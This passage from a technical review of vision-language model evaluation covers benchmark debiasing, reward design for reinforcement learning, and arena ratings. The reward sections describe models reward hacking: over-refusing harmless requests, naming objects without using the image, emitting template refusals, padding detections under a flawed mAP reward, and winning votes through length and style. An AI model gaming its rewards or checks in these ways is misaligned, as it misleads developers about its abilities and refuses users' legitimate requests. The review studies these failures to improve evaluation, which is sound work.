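| Debiased, before fine-tuning | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased, after fine-tuning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The fine-tuned model's blind score, measured without the video, fell by 12.7 points, from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell by 8.4. The blind score was bound to fall somewhat because the filters targeted questions with predictable answers. The wider gap between the two scores is more informative, because removing 54% of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average.

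Debiasing only partly fixed the problem. Fine-tuning still raised the blind score on the debiased set by 11.7 points, about two thirds of the 17.4-point gain with the video. Brown and colleagues recommend rerunning the stress test on any refined benchmark before its release, but they did not rerun it on this set.

The gap changed little for most of the seven models. It widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a video model for spatial reasoning, by 4.3 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B and by 2.2 for InternVL3-9B. For the other four, the change was between −0.5 and +0.9 points. The two models with the largest increases also had the highest blind scores on the original benchmark. Removing the answer patterns has little effect on a model that never learned them, so a small change in the gap for such a model does not mean that the repair failed.

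The same point makes a test on MMMU harder to interpret. Brown and colleagues removed 100 questions from MMMU, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range produced by 1,000 random removals. This fits the finding that MMMU has few patterns to learn, but the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

### What pruning costs

The filters changed what VSI-Bench measures. They cut the number of medium-difficulty questions about relative direction from 378 to 54 (85.7%), but the number of easy ones only from 217 to 212 (2.3%). A score of 50% on 54 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to tell similar models apart. Brown and colleagues therefore present VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test to use alongside the original.

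Which questions are removed also depends on the detector. When the language model and the random forest were each used to select 200 VSI-Bench questions, only about 19 questions were in both sets. Different ranking methods may explain part of this, because the language model's selections were based on its gain from training and the forest's on its score alone. Either way, two designers could follow the same procedure with different detectors and release quite different benchmarks.

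Developers have since used the debiased set as evidence that their models rely on what they see. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models fell by only 6.3 points, from 62.7 to 56.4 and from 63.3 to 57.0, and cites this as a sign of robust spatial understanding. But the size of the fall is a poor guide to whether a model relies on shortcuts. When given the video, LLaVA-Video-7B lost about 15% of its score both before and after the fine-tuning that taught it the shortcuts. The Ouroboros models lost less, about 10%, but this does not show how much they could answer without the video.

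*SIMS-V* (2025) makes a similar argument, citing gains of 7.7 and 5.4 points on the debiased set after training on simulated scenes. Patterns in simulated scenes may differ from those in VSI-Bench, so shortcuts are a less likely explanation for the gains. Still, LLaVA-Video-7B gained 11.7 points on the same set without any video. Blind runs before and after training would show how much of the gains in *SIMS-V* could have come from the text alone.

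## Training a model against automatic answer checks

Mistakes in a scoring rule do more harm when the rule becomes a training reward. Yao and colleagues studied this with Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They compared several rewards and used a separate oracle to judge the answers.

In their main task, Safety VQA, the model receives an image and a request and has to decide whether to answer or refuse. For example, it should help with a question about a holiday photograph but refuse to explain how to build a weapon shown in a picture. They first trained each model to imitate 2,439 example responses, 88% of them to harmless requests, so that it would start out giving proper answers. They then ran reinforcement learning on 415 harmless and 234 risky requests, and used a test set of 320 requests. A second version of the training and test sets added requests whose risk was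 unclear.

### Three rewards for the same task

The **outcome-only** reward looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and awards points according to the risk label:

| Request | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Unclear | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Yao and colleagues made these points uneven on purpose. Suppose a model sees only harmless and risky requests, and thinks a request is risky with probability $p$. On average, refusing earns more than answering by

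$$6p - 3(1-p) = 9p - 3,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one third. In the training set, 36% of the requests were risky. A model that could not tell them apart would therefore average +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything.

The reward also doesn't depend on the content of an answer. It deducts 0.01 for each word and adds 0.1 if the response has more than five words. For a harmless request, "The picture shows an everyday scene" scores 1.54, while a careful answer of 100 words scores 0.60. So this reward favours short, empty answers as well as refusals.

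The **answer-aware** reward gives less weight to the decision to refuse and adds points for words that also appear in a reference response:

$$k = 3\sqrt{\text{share of the reference's words that appear in the response}}.$$

A response that contains a quarter of the reference's words earns half of the three points. The score does not depend on meaning, so if the reference is "The ladder is safe to climb", the response "The ladder is not safe to climb" earns all three.

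The **evidence-aware** reward adds a list of about 19 things visible in each image, which another model extracted beforehand. A response earns points for mentioning them and loses points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference. It can therefore earn points for naming a listed object even if it says something false about it, and lose points for a true detail missing from both.

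### How to tell whether training produced bad answers

The oracle was Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family as the models being trained. It received the image, the request, the risk label and the reference response. It labelled a response a hack if, for instance, the response refused unnecessarily, ignored the question or gave only a stock phrase.

The reward hacking rate is the share of all the trained model's responses with that label. The newly rewarded failure rate covers only the responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same request:

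$$\mathrm{NRFR} = \Pr\bigl[\text{hack} \;\big|\; r(y_{\text{trained}}) > r(y_{\text{start}})\bigr].$$

Suppose a trained model gives 1,000 responses and 300 are hacks, a hacking rate of 30%. If 400 of the responses earned more reward than the starting model's, and 180 of those are hacks, the newly rewarded failure rate is 45%. Among the other 600 responses, 120 are hacks, or 20%, so hacks are more than twice as common among the responses that gained reward.

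Yao and colleagues found that the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models, under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards. They conclude that training creates failures. But a failure can count as "newly rewarded" even if the starting model also failed on the same request. If the starting model had also refused 100 of those 180 requests, in slightly longer sentences, the trained model's shorter refusals would earn more reward and count as newly rewarded failures. Training would then have introduced at most 80 of the 180 failures.

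Comparing the two models' answers directly avoids this problem. In a separate test, the oracle scored the starting and trained models' responses side by side from 0 to 10. The reward-oracle gap is the average change in score, and the worse rate is the share of responses whose score fell. The worse rate counts a fall from 9 to 8.5 the same as a fall from 9 to 1, so it needs to be read together with the average. The prompt identified the trained model's response and always put it second, which could have biased the scores.

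### Larger models and better rewards

These are the hacking rates on the 320 clear-cut requests:

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Most of the improvement under the outcome-only reward came between the 2B and 8B models. The 8B and 32B models differed by only about three responses, far too few to show that the larger model was better.

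The 32B model's hacking rate of 18.3% also understates how much its responses worsened during training. The oracle scored 54.9% of them lower than before training, and their average score fell by 0.64 points, so many responses must have become worse without becoming hacks. The per-word deduction may explain some of this decline, since a model can raise its reward by cutting useful detail. A run without that deduction would show how much of the decline it caused.

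With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose at every model size, but by as little as 0.01 points for the 8B model. The average alone doesn't show that 35–42% of individual responses from the three smaller models got worse, as did 26.4% of those from the 32B model.

Adding unclear requests raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward. Some of that increase came from the reward's design, which scored refusals of these requests higher, while the reference responses answered them with a brief safety note. A model that learned the reward perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the reference on every unclear request. Hacking rates still rose by 3–5 percentage points under the answer-aware reward, which favoured answering, so the higher score for refusing does not fully explain the increase.

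In the chart result mentioned earlier, the format-only reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy rose 1.1-fold, but these ratios depend partly on the starting values. If a reward starts at 0.2 out of 1 and accuracy at 70%, the reward can rise at most fivefold and accuracy at most 1.43-fold. Yao and colleagues also report the gain in accuracy per unit of reward, which was 0.172 for the format-only reward and 0.724–0.769 for answer-aware rewards.

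### Refusals, invented evidence and templates

Models over-refuse when rewards make refusing safer than answering. They invent evidence when a checker credits visual details that the model has not properly used or that the image doesn't contain. A response can combine the two problems, as in Yao and colleagues' example "I cannot assist. The image contains knives.", which refuses and lists an object without engaging with the picture.

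An extreme reward was designed to produce the third kind of failure, fixed templates. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1. Long responses lost further points. The best strategy was to answer every request with that exact refusal sentence.

Yao and colleagues used this reward to compare three training algorithms on models with 2B to 8B parameters. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with its group's average, had hacking rates of 48–53%. RLOO, a related method, had rates of 67–68%, while DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. They recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable, but GRPO was also the slowest to gain reward at 2B. An algorithm that learns slowly will look safe when the reward is this bad, so comparing the algorithms at equal reward would separate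 slow learning from real resistance to hacking.

### Does a more reliable visual check help?

At every size, the evidence-aware reward led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues blame the keyword check. On charts, they replaced it with a VLM that checked whether a response's claims matched the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that adding visual evidence to a reward helps only if the check is reliable.

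That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the check, because the task and the scoring also changed. The keyword version ran on safety requests and the VLM version on charts. In the VLM version, the VLM's verdict replaced both the credit for evidence and the deduction for unsupported words.

The oracle is also a problem on charts, because the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, supplied the reward during training. Training may have taught the model to match Qwen3-VL-235B's judgments, including any mistaken ones, and Qwen3-VL-235B then graded the result. An appendix says the oracle was never called during training, but the main text and the reward description contradict this for charts.

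The differences are also small. The keyword check added 2.2 to 3.4 points, or 7 to 11 responses out of 320. A rate of 25% on 320 requests has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so no single difference is convincing, although all four are increases. The 2B result is somewhat stronger when unclear requests are included (36.7% against 30.6%). For charts, the change is only 1.5 points, and the appendices do not describe the test data.

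A better experiment would run both checks on both tasks, with the same number of points available, and have people or a model from another developer grade the results. For now, the safety results are a reason to distrust keyword checks, but the chart result is weak evidence that a VLM judge solves the problem.

### A detector that listed everything

A reward can also go wrong when it uses a standard benchmark formula. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw boxes around all the objects named in a prompt. Their first reward was mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detection, which combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its boxes that are right.

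The standard program for calculating mAP skips any category that is absent from the image's answer key. Suppose an image contains a dog and a cat, and the prompt asks for dogs, cats and bicycles. A model that boxes the dog and the cat correctly but also draws a box for a bicycle that isn't there gets a full score, because the program skips the bicycle category. During training, the prompts regularly included one to three absent objects. The model learned to report everything on the list, and its outputs became much longer.

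Shen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of boxes in the answer key}}{\text{number of boxes in the response}}\right).$$

In the example, the response has three boxes and the answer key has two, so the reward falls to two thirds. The table compares the models on a filtered part of the COCO photograph collection and on OVDEval, a harder detection benchmark.

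| Model | COCO | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| Trained with mAP as the reward | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| Trained with mAP and the count penalty | 21.1 | 31.0 |

Training on mAP lowered the score on the COCO test, even though the test also used mAP, because the two calculations handled absent objects differently. The reward was calculated from one image at a time, while the test checked for all 80 COCO categories in every image and pooled the results. A falsely detected bicycle therefore counted against the model as long as some other image contained a real one. A test that scored each image separately could have missed the problem.

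The count penalty is still a proxy for finding the right objects. It does not directly penalize a model for drawing too few boxes, though missed objects already lower mAP. *Artemis* (2025) describes a later reward that scores the position of the boxes, their labels and how completely they cover the objects, and penalizes a count that does not match the answer key.

For tasks with a single object, the reward is often the overlap between the model's box and the reference box, and this reward can have a similar weakness. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) trained a 4B medical model with rewards for overlap and format, which raised its average overlap by 0.37 points across all tasks but lowered it by 4.55 points on tasks that required recognizing a lesion or structure. This is possibly because the model is rewarded for a box that overlaps the right area even if it has misidentified the finding.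 The drop did not appear in a 9B model, so it may depend on the model's size.

One remedy is to require more overlap as training proceeds, which Vision-R1 does, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. The box around two men in the earlier example would then earn credit only at the start of training.

### Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee better vision

Even a fair check of the final answer may not teach a model to look. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions, rewarding correct answers. They then repeated the training with a plain grey picture in place of every diagram. Both models received the real diagrams at test time:

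| Training | Accuracy with real diagrams | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | |
| With real diagrams | 41.3% | 23.8 |
| With grey pictures | 30.0% | 12.5 |

Training without diagrams still produced about half of the gain in the 3B model and 78% of it in a 7B model. Better formatting does not seem to explain this, since the 3B model's share was also about half on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer.

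When Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams from the test, neither trained model gained more than about 4 points. So the model trained on grey pictures was still using the diagrams at test time. It may have become better at geometry or at applying what it could already see, but a developer could easily mistake its higher score for an improvement in vision.

Longer training with real diagrams raised scores on the geometry questions but weakened a visual skill. After 400 steps, two runs reached 43.6% and 45.3% on those questions. On a separate test that required locating a named point in two versions of a plot, their accuracy fell from 45.5% before training to 40.7% and 41.3%.

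*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also found that benchmark gains did not come with steady gains in vision. Its visual measure credits an answer only if the model is right with the real image and wrong with a black one, so a model that can see the answer loses credit if it also learns to guess it without the image.

Ye and colleagues got a different result when they changed the questions and kept the same kind of reward. They generated plots of labelled points and asked, for instance, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with another that had the same question but one changed fact. In one pair, the lowest point moved from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the correct answer changed from −1 to 6. A model had to find the lowest point to earn the reward reliably.

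After 100 training steps, a 7B model's accuracy on plots more crowded than those it had trained on rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with grey pictures produced essentially no gain after 30 steps. Another version kept the pictures but added a caption from which the model could read the answer. Its gain at 30 steps was 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 without the caption, although both models earned nearly the maximum reward for correctness.

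Developers should look for shortcuts in the training questions as well as in the benchmark. The plots are artificial, however, and training only on them lowered accuracy on a set of ordinary questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture in which one third of the questions used plots avoided that loss and kept more than 80% of the gain on the plots.

### Penalizing answers that ignore the video

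Another approach is to penalize a model when its answer does not depend on the visual input. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about videos and measured how often shuffling the frames left its answers unchanged. With a reward for correct answers and format, the share of unchanged answers rose from about 75–78% to 91%, mostly between training steps 16 and 24. A second run followed almost the same course.

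Xu then subtracted a penalty whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. A penalty of 1 lowered the share of unchanged answers to 67%, and a penalty of 2 lowered it to 48%. Accuracy also fell, from 82% to 61% and 55% respectively. He interprets the lost accuracy as the part that had come from the shortcut.

Another explanation is the penalty itself. A correct answer in the right format earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. If the model still answers correctly when the frames are shuffled, a penalty of 1 reduces its reward to 0, so it would earn more by answering wrongly. The penalty therefore suits only questions whose answers depend on the order of events, not questions such as "What colour is the car?", which a model can answer properly from any frame.

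Starting the penalty before step 16 lowered the share of unchanged answers to 60%, while starting it after the rise left the share at 78–88%. All of these results come from one model and one kind of penalty.

### Checking what the model saw before crediting its answer

A model can give a correct answer after a false description, as in the chart example from Yao and colleagues. The answer can even contradict the model's own reasoning. In one example from *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), researchers inserted a false statement that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture. The model repeated the statement in its reasoning, then correctly answered "bottom right". *CORA* (2026) found that such mismatches persisted during training and often became more common. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often.

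Several research groups therefore reward perception separately. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, have the model write down what it sees in marked passages. The check works as follows:

1. The VLM describes the relevant parts of the image, reasons about them and answers the question.
2. A text-only language model receives the question and the descriptions, but not the image.
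3. If the text-only model reaches the correct answer, the descriptions earn a perception reward.
4. If the VLM's own answer is wrong but its descriptions passed, training penalizes the descriptions less. If both failed, it penalizes them more.

On V*, a benchmark of small visual details, their 7B model scored 86.6, compared with 79.7 without the perception reward. A version that skipped step 4 and added the perception reward directly to the answer reward scored 83.1. Removing the perception reward made almost no difference on MMMU and MathVista, which depend more on reasoning.

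To test the check, three people judged whether 979 descriptions contained enough information to work out the answer. The text-only model's verdict matched the majority's for 86.3% of them. The model passed 44 descriptions that the majority rejected, which is the more worrying kind of error. These make up 4.5% of the sample, but 13% of the 339 descriptions that the majority found insufficient. Training could make such descriptions more common, so the agreement needs to be measured again on the trained model's output.

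A poor description could pass in two obvious ways. The VLM could write its guess at the answer into the description, and the text-only model could copy it. The text-only model could also answer without the description, as it might when asked the height of a refrigerator. A designer could catch the second problem by first running the text-only model without the description, then giving credit only for questions it cannot answer alone.

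Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* that ordinary training on correct answers reduced a model's reasoning errors but hardly changed its perception errors. Their method, PEARL, replaces free descriptions with a checklist of short, simple questions about the image in each training problem, such as how many sides a shape has. The model answers the checklist five times. If every answer is wrong, training skips the main problem. Otherwise, the average checklist score, capped at 0.5, determines how strongly the model learns from its answers to that problem.

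The requirement for training on a problem is very lenient. With four checklist questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer out of 20 is enough, though the resulting score of 0.05 makes the training step small. The model answers the checklist separately from the main problem, so it can count the sides correctly on the checklist and still invent a detail in its reasoning on the main problem. All its answers to the main problem get the same weight, whether or not they describe the image faithfully.

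Across six reasoning benchmarks, PEARL's 7B model averaged 47.9, compared with 44.2 for ordinary GRPO and 40.1 before training. The abstract reports a 6.6-point advantage over GRPO on MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams, but the detailed results show 4.4 points for the 7B model and 5.6 for the 3B model.

Newer rewards use other signs of perception. *ThinkWise* (2026) rewards stronger "visual engagement" as well as correct answers, although a model can engage with an image and still misread it. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a checker called PERCEVAL to find the words that contribute to a hallucination, and makes only those words less likely. Its developers argue that this is harder to exploit than a single score for the whole response, and they cite a stable training curve as evidence that the model did not learn to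 deceive the checker. But a stable curve does not show whether errors that PERCEVAL overlooks became more common. People could find out by checking samples of answers from before and after training against the images.

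## Ranking models by pairwise comparison

Many requests about images, such as explaining a joke or captioning a holiday photograph, have no single right answer. For these, a benchmark designer can use pairwise comparison, which rates each model by how often people prefer its answers to another model's. People often prefer correct answers, but they also like long, tidy and confident ones.

### How a public arena works

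The best-known site for such comparisons started in April 2023 with text models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes its method. A user types any request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user can then keep chatting or vote for one of the models, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer, because a voter who knows the name may vote for the brand.

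The vision arena on the same site works the same way. If a user uploads an image with the first message, the site picks two VLMs, and only votes from these conversations count towards the vision ranking.

Nobody checks the votes against the image. Users can check the total on a receipt by looking at it, but someone who asks for the name of a mushroom probably doesn't know it and may vote for the answer that sounds more certain.

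### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each VLM one rating, $R$, and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one beats the other:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

The 400 sets the scale, which arenas borrowed from chess. A lead of 100 points gives $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, or 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
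| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. A model could have a rating of 1300 while getting most questions wrong, provided its opponents did worse.

A program finds the ratings by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row $X_i$ with one column per model, containing 1 for the model shown first, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The outcome $Y_i$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The program then chooses the strengths $\beta$ that make the recorded votes most probable:

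$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta}\sum_{i}\Bigl[Y_i\log\sigma(X_i^\top\beta)+(1-Y_i)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(X_i^\top\beta)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Multiplying a strength by about 174 converts it to the 400-point scale.

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The fit puts A 100 points above B and 200 above C, and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even though the two have not been compared directly. If A then wins only 60 of 100 battles against C, no set of three ratings matches all the results, and the new fit puts A 57 points above B and 114 above C. Results like this can occur if C is good at the kind of request that A handles badly. A single rating hides such differences, which is one reason arenas also publish ratings by category.

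**Ties.** The formula covers only wins and losses. *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) counts every vote twice and splits the tied votes equally between the two sides. If A wins 45 battles, B wins 25 and 30 are ties, the result becomes 60 to 40, which gives A a lead of 70 points. Leaving out the ties would give A a lead of 102 points. Splitting ties also treats two good answers the same as two bad ones. In the *WILDVISION* data, 12% of votes were ordinary ties and 16% were "both bad".

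Early arena rankings used online Elo, which updates both models' ratings after each battle, so the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. A model gains $K(S-E)$ points, where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the expected value of $S$ given the two ratings, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, with $K=32$, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings move to 1016 and 984. B's win then earns it 17.5 points, because it was rated lower, and B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once and rates the two equally in both cases. Elo suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but a released model normally stays the same.

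**Confidence intervals.** More votes make a rating more precise. For two closely matched models, the standard error of the gap between them is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ direct votes. A thousand votes give an error of about 11 points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 4,800. To estimate the uncertainty across a whole leaderboard, a program can repeatedly sample the real votes at random with replacement, refit the ratings each time, and measure how much each rating varies.

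Chiang and colleagues also propose a ranking that allows for this uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published the vision arena's first table in June 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro had 1171 points and GPT-4 Turbo had 1167, but their intervals overlapped, so they shared third place.

These intervals account only for chance in which votes came in, not for changes in what users ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, with the mix of tasks changing halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking, because its earlier results still counted even though it was never tested on the new mix. The paper also found that 205 of 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had nearly stopped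 receiving battles.

### WildVision and VisionArena

WildVision was an early arena for VLMs. It collected more than 20,000 conversations with over 20 models, and 8,076 votes in 102 days. Most users asked the models to recognise, describe or analyse something. The most common subject was entertainment, mainly games, films and television, followed by others such as city scenes, specialist material and people.

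VisionArena came from the larger Chatbot Arena site. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released 200,000 conversations with 45 VLMs in 138 languages, plus 30,000 battles with votes. Users asked the models to do things such as read text, explain humour, write stories from pictures, solve homework, interpret diagrams and turn a design into code.

Arena users upload whatever they have and may ask vague questions, whereas an editor has usually checked that an exam question has one clear answer. Users may also correct the model or change their minds during the conversation. In one VisionArena conversation, a user uploaded a transport map and asked which line connected two stations. Every model that Chou and colleagues tried got it wrong, and three leading models named three different lines. Their collection of failures also includes a visual pun about the square root of a cat,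 which depends on noticing that the markings on the cat's fur look like a smaller cat.

People make different requests in battles, where they vote between two models' answers, than in direct chats with one model. Chou and colleagues found more captioning, humour and creative writing in battles, and more coding, homework and diagrams in direct chats. They suspect that people use direct chat for free help with everyday work. If so, the ranking gives extra weight to requests that people make for fun. The data also contain few medical images or requests from people who need help seeing, and the users probably lean towards science and technology.

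Voters seem to apply reasonable standards. VisionArena had experts judge 100 battles that users had also judged. Users and experts agreed 72% of the time when ties were left out, while the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. WildVision found similar agreement, 72.5%, between its users and two experts. But VisionArena's experts were doctoral students stating their own preferences, so the comparison does not show how often either group checked an answer against the image.

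### The vision arena in 2026

The vision arena has grown from nine models to well over a hundred. The October 2025 figures come from LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025), and the March 2026 figures come from Arena (2026), as the site is now called. Mehr News, an Iranian news agency, gives the latest totals, from about August 2026, in its survey of the site's rankings, *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*.

| Date | Votes | Models |
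|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 17,429 | 9 |
| October 2025 | 532,681 | 79 |
| March 2026 | 694,202 | 102 |
| About August 2026 | over 1.18 million | 146 |

In the August figures, Claude Fable 5 led with 1315 points, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Opus 4.7 with 1301 each. A 14-point lead means winning about 52% of battles. Arena added six more models on 9 October, including versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

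Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. In March, a Google model led with 1288 points, give or take 8, and its true rank could have been anywhere from first to fourth. An OpenAI model in third place had only 2,922 votes and a range from first to sixth. When a developer uses such a table to call its model "number one", the model may actually be tied with others.

### Replacing the voters with a judge model

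A new model can need days or weeks to collect enough votes. For a faster estimate, a designer can use a fixed set of requests and have a judge model compare the new model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. WildVision's automatic benchmark, WV-Bench, has 500 requests and uses GPT-4o as the judge and Claude 3 Sonnet as the opponent. The judge picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse.

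VisionArena-Bench also has 500 requests and uses GPT-4o as the judge, but it compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o judges each pair twice, with the positions swapped, because judge models can favour an answer for its position. Chou and colleagues kept only single-turn English requests and sampled them evenly across topics.

Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between the rankings of models on WV-Bench and in their own arena. When Chou and colleagues compared benchmark rankings of 16 models with the ranking in the public vision arena, the correlation was 0.80 for WV-Bench and 0.97 for their own VisionArena-Bench. Another of their measures implies that VisionArena-Bench ordered about 6 of the 120 pairs of models differently from the voters, and WV-Bench about 18. Each benchmark seems to best predict the ranking in the arena that supplied its requests. The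 16 models also differed greatly in strength, which makes a ranking easier to reproduce.

The choice of opponent can matter more than these correlations suggest. Chou and colleagues scored the same models against both opponents:

| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 66.2 | 87.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 86.3 |

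Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 13 points behind GPT-4o in the first column and almost level in the second, partly because scores bunch together near the top when the opponent is weak. But if the scores are shares of wins, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the first gap to 97 rating points and the second to about 8, when the gap between two models should be the same whichever opponent they both face. The judge may have favored different qualities depending on the answer it was comparing with. A designer can check for this by using several opponents from different developers.

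GPT-4o also ranked first when it was the judge and GPT-4 Turbo was the opponent, while human voters ranked the Gemini model first. The difference between the two top models is within the margin of error, so the result is not evidence that GPT-4o favoured itself, but a judge from another developer would avoid this possible bias.

### Length, formatting and tone

A model can win votes by writing answers that only look better, like the earlier chart answer that gave the right value but described the line incorrectly.

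To separate style from the rest, Chou and colleagues added it to the regression. For each battle, they calculated the normalised difference between the two answers in length, use of bold type, lists, headings and number of named entities (people, places and other things with names). With these differences in $Z_i$ and their effects in $\gamma$, the model becomes

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma\bigl(X_i^\top\beta + Z_i^\top\gamma\bigr).$$

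The regression estimates the models' strengths, $\beta$, and the style coefficients, $\gamma$, together. If longer answers win more often than their models' strengths predict, the coefficient for length rises and the ratings of wordy models fall. This adjustment is called style control.

Length had the largest effect of the style features, with a coefficient of 0.27 overall and 0.46 for captioning. A one-unit advantage in normalised length difference therefore has about the same effect as a rating lead of 47 points overall and 80 for captioning. Between two equally strong models, an answer with that advantage would win 57% of the time overall and 61% for captioning. Named entities had the second-largest effect overall, with a coefficient of 0.13, while the coefficient for bold type was 0.05.

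Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against another, which gives it a lead of 70 points, and its answers are always one unit longer. If the overall coefficient applies, length accounts for 47 of those points and the adjusted lead is 23.

Votes on captions are probably sensitive to style because most models can describe a picture adequately, which leaves voters little to compare except the writing. Voters called both answers bad in 11% of captioning battles, compared with 31% of homework battles.

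After style control, InternVL2, Reka Flash and LLaVA 1.6 dropped in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose. The larger version of InternVL2 averaged 515 tokens per answer on VisionArena-Bench, compared with 155 for Claude 3 Haiku. Chou and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained their models to write long or attractive answers, which they call "preference hacking". They add that this isn't necessarily bad, and some users do want a clear layout.

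Style control can also remove credit for real quality, so an adjusted rating is not necessarily more accurate than a raw one. A long caption may win because it mentions a child in the background that the short one missed. The regression has no data on why the longer caption won, so it may attribute part of that advantage to length.

The adjustment also misses anything that nobody has measured, and a confident tone, flattery and invented details are hard to measure. Counting named entities does not identify invented details, because "a 1967 Ford Mustang in Chicago" contains more named entities than "an old red car" whether or not the car is a Mustang. If an invented detail makes an answer more popular without making it longer, the model's adjusted rating still benefits.

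A better defence is to measure accuracy separately. According to Mehr News, Arena added a factuality measure to its text and search rankings in 2026. The measure extracts checkable claims from the answers and verifies them. A version for images would have to check each claim against the picture, which is harder to automate.

Organised groups can also distort a ranking by voting repeatedly for a model they have learned to recognise.

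### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can also inflate its arena rating, even if every vote is honest, by testing many variants privately and publishing only the highest score, which is partly luck. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main arena shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. They counted 10 from Google on the main arena and none from academic laboratories.

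Suppose ten variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 8 points. The highest of ten independent ratings is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-rated variant looks about 12 points better than it is. With 27 variants, the overestimate grows to about 16 points.

Usually the variants differ a little in strength as well. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is still 8, the highest-rated of ten will score about 20 points above the average. About 12 of those points are real and 8 are luck. Fresh votes should remove the 8 points of luck, but the 12 will remain because arena users do prefer that variant, though it may not interpret images more accurately than the others.

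Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a VLM from Cohere. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The intervals were about 20 points either way, so the 17-point difference is noise. Still, a developer could have gained four places by publishing only the higher score.

Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The gap is about twice its standard error and may be partly real. Both had been candidates for release because each did slightly better on different benchmarks, so the arena result could easily have determined which one the public received.

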